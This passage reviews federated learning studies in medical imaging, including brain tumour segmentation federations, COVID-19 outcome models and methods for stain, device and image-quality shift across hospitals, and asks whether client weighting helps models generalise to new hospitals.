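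Only one of the five teams that entered this task designed its method for shifted data. That method recomputed the network's normalisation statistics on each test scan and came ninth of the 41. No team used the information about which hospital each training scan came from, and Zenk and colleagues say whether using it would make models more robust is an open question.

Some apparent failures were errors in the reference labels. One of the organisers inspected 1,201 test scans and found major labelling errors in 125. The 20% of scans on which a leading model disagreed most with the label (about 240) contained 54.4% of the errors (about 68). More than two thirds of these 240 scans had no major labelling error, so giving them all less weight would mostly penalise usable labels.

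### More hospitals, with ordinary weights

The largest real federation predates these results. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati and colleagues worked with 71 hospitals to train a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They started from a public model built on 231 patients from 16 sites, and the final model drew on 6,314 patients.

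Six other sites, with 590 patients in total, took no part in any stage of training. On their scans, the final model's Dice score was 15% higher than the public model's for the enhancing part of the tumour, 27% higher for the tumour core and 16% higher for the whole tumour. These gains are relative, so a 33% gain for the tumour core on new patients from the participating hospitals meant a rise from 0.62 to about 0.82.

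This is strong evidence that a federated model can improve at real hospitals that did not train it, but it does not support weighting, because Manthe and colleagues report that the federation used FedAvg. The gains came from extra training on more data. The number of patients and the variety of hospitals grew together, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

The study's intermediate results show that the benefit of adding sites levelled off. Expanding from 16 sites to 35 greatly improved the model's performance on a shared set of 154 outside scans. The further expansion to 71 sites more than doubled the number of patients but brought no significant gain. A combination of four models, each trained separately at one of the largest cancer centres, also did not perform significantly differently from the final model. With so few scans, the test could have missed small differences.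 Wrong labels at one participating hospital did not visibly lower the global model's average score.

Studies of COVID-19 support the value of collaboration but provide less evidence about new hospitals. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 20 institutions to predict patients' oxygen needs from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. The global model's average AUC, the area measure also used to grade detectors, was 16% higher than that of local models on each institution's own test patients. Averaged over all the institutions' test sets, it was 38% higher. The second figure mainly reflects how badly a model from one hospital performs at others. All the test sets came from institutions that had helped train the global model.

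*Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* (2021) tested a model trained across three Hong Kong hospitals on four datasets from outside that network, in mainland China and Germany. The study shows that such a test is feasible, but its 132 patients across all seven centres are too few to support fine comparisons between methods.

More recent results suggest that the amount of local data explains much of what member hospitals gain from federation. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a small neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A hospital with few patients benefits from almost any additional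 data, whether or not the other hospitals resemble the places where the model will later be used.

Separating these causes would take two controlled comparisons. Comparing a model trained on 1,000 patients from four hospitals with one trained on 1,000 patients from forty would show the effect of variety. Keeping the patients fixed and changing only the weighting would show the effect of that change. In both comparisons, the models would need to be tested at hospitals outside the network.

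### Devices and stains in recent medical studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine particular differences between hospitals more closely, but the three below all simulate their federations on public data.

Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the colours vary with the chemicals and the scanner. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *FedStain*, argue that most methods describe these colours only by their mean and variance. Two stains can have the same mean and variance but still differ. Suppose one colour value is −1 or 1 with equal probability at one laboratory, while at another it is −0.5 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the second is lopsided, with a skewness of 1.5 instead of 0. FedStain's clients share skewness and kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are, and use them to create more realistic colour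 variations during training.

FedStain was up to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on Camelyon17 and on a federation built from MIDOG, another public pathology collection. It changes both the augmentation and the aggregation, so this figure does not measure the effect of the extra statistics alone.

In *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance*, Pavan, Caligiuri and colleagues (2026) study three types of dermatoscope, the instrument doctors use to photograph skin lesions. They divide images from the public ISIC Archive among 85 simulated clients, each with one type of device. A generator trained on other public images gives every client artificial examples, mostly of the classes it lacks. Clients with the rarest device get four times as many of these examples as clients with the most common one. The server then combines the clients' models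 with FedAvg.

The generator is given the type of lesion but not the type of device, so its images need not look like those from the rare dermatoscope. They may instead help by balancing the classes. If the server counts artificial images as part of a client's data, they also increase the aggregation weight of clients with rare devices. All three device types appear in training, so the experiment tests a remedy for under-represented devices and does not show how the model would handle a new one.

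Of these methods, FedISM+ comes closest to providing a shift signal. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift*, designed it for networks in which a few clients have noisy or blurred images. Each client measures how far its loss can rise when the model's parameters change slightly. A client whose loss can rise from 0.3 to 0.5 has a perturbed loss of 0.5 and a sharpness of 0.2. The server gives more weight to clients with high values, because a model sensitive to such changes tends to do worse on new data. They tested FedISM+ on public brain scans and skin images. The clients differed in image quality, so the results do not directly show how the method handles a new scanner or stain.

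None of these hospital studies reports using an OOD score to weight samples or clients during training. They used signals such as validation loss, recent progress and distance from the average model, which measure how training is going at a client but don't directly measure how unfamiliar a hospital's images are.

The next FeTS round could supply the missing comparison with plain averaging, because entrants receive FedAvg as one of three reference methods. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, October 2026) describes the design, but there are no results yet. The neural network is fixed, and the training data comes from 26 hospitals with between 4 and 542 patients each.

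In a new second task, the model must distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour. Sixteen of the hospitals have only gliomas and two have only meningiomas, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital instead of the tumour. A rule that favours high loss might give the two meningioma hospitals more influence, while one that favours typical updates might suppress them. Comparing each rule's scores with FedAvg's on hidden scans from hospitals that did not train the model would show whether either rule helps at a new hospital.
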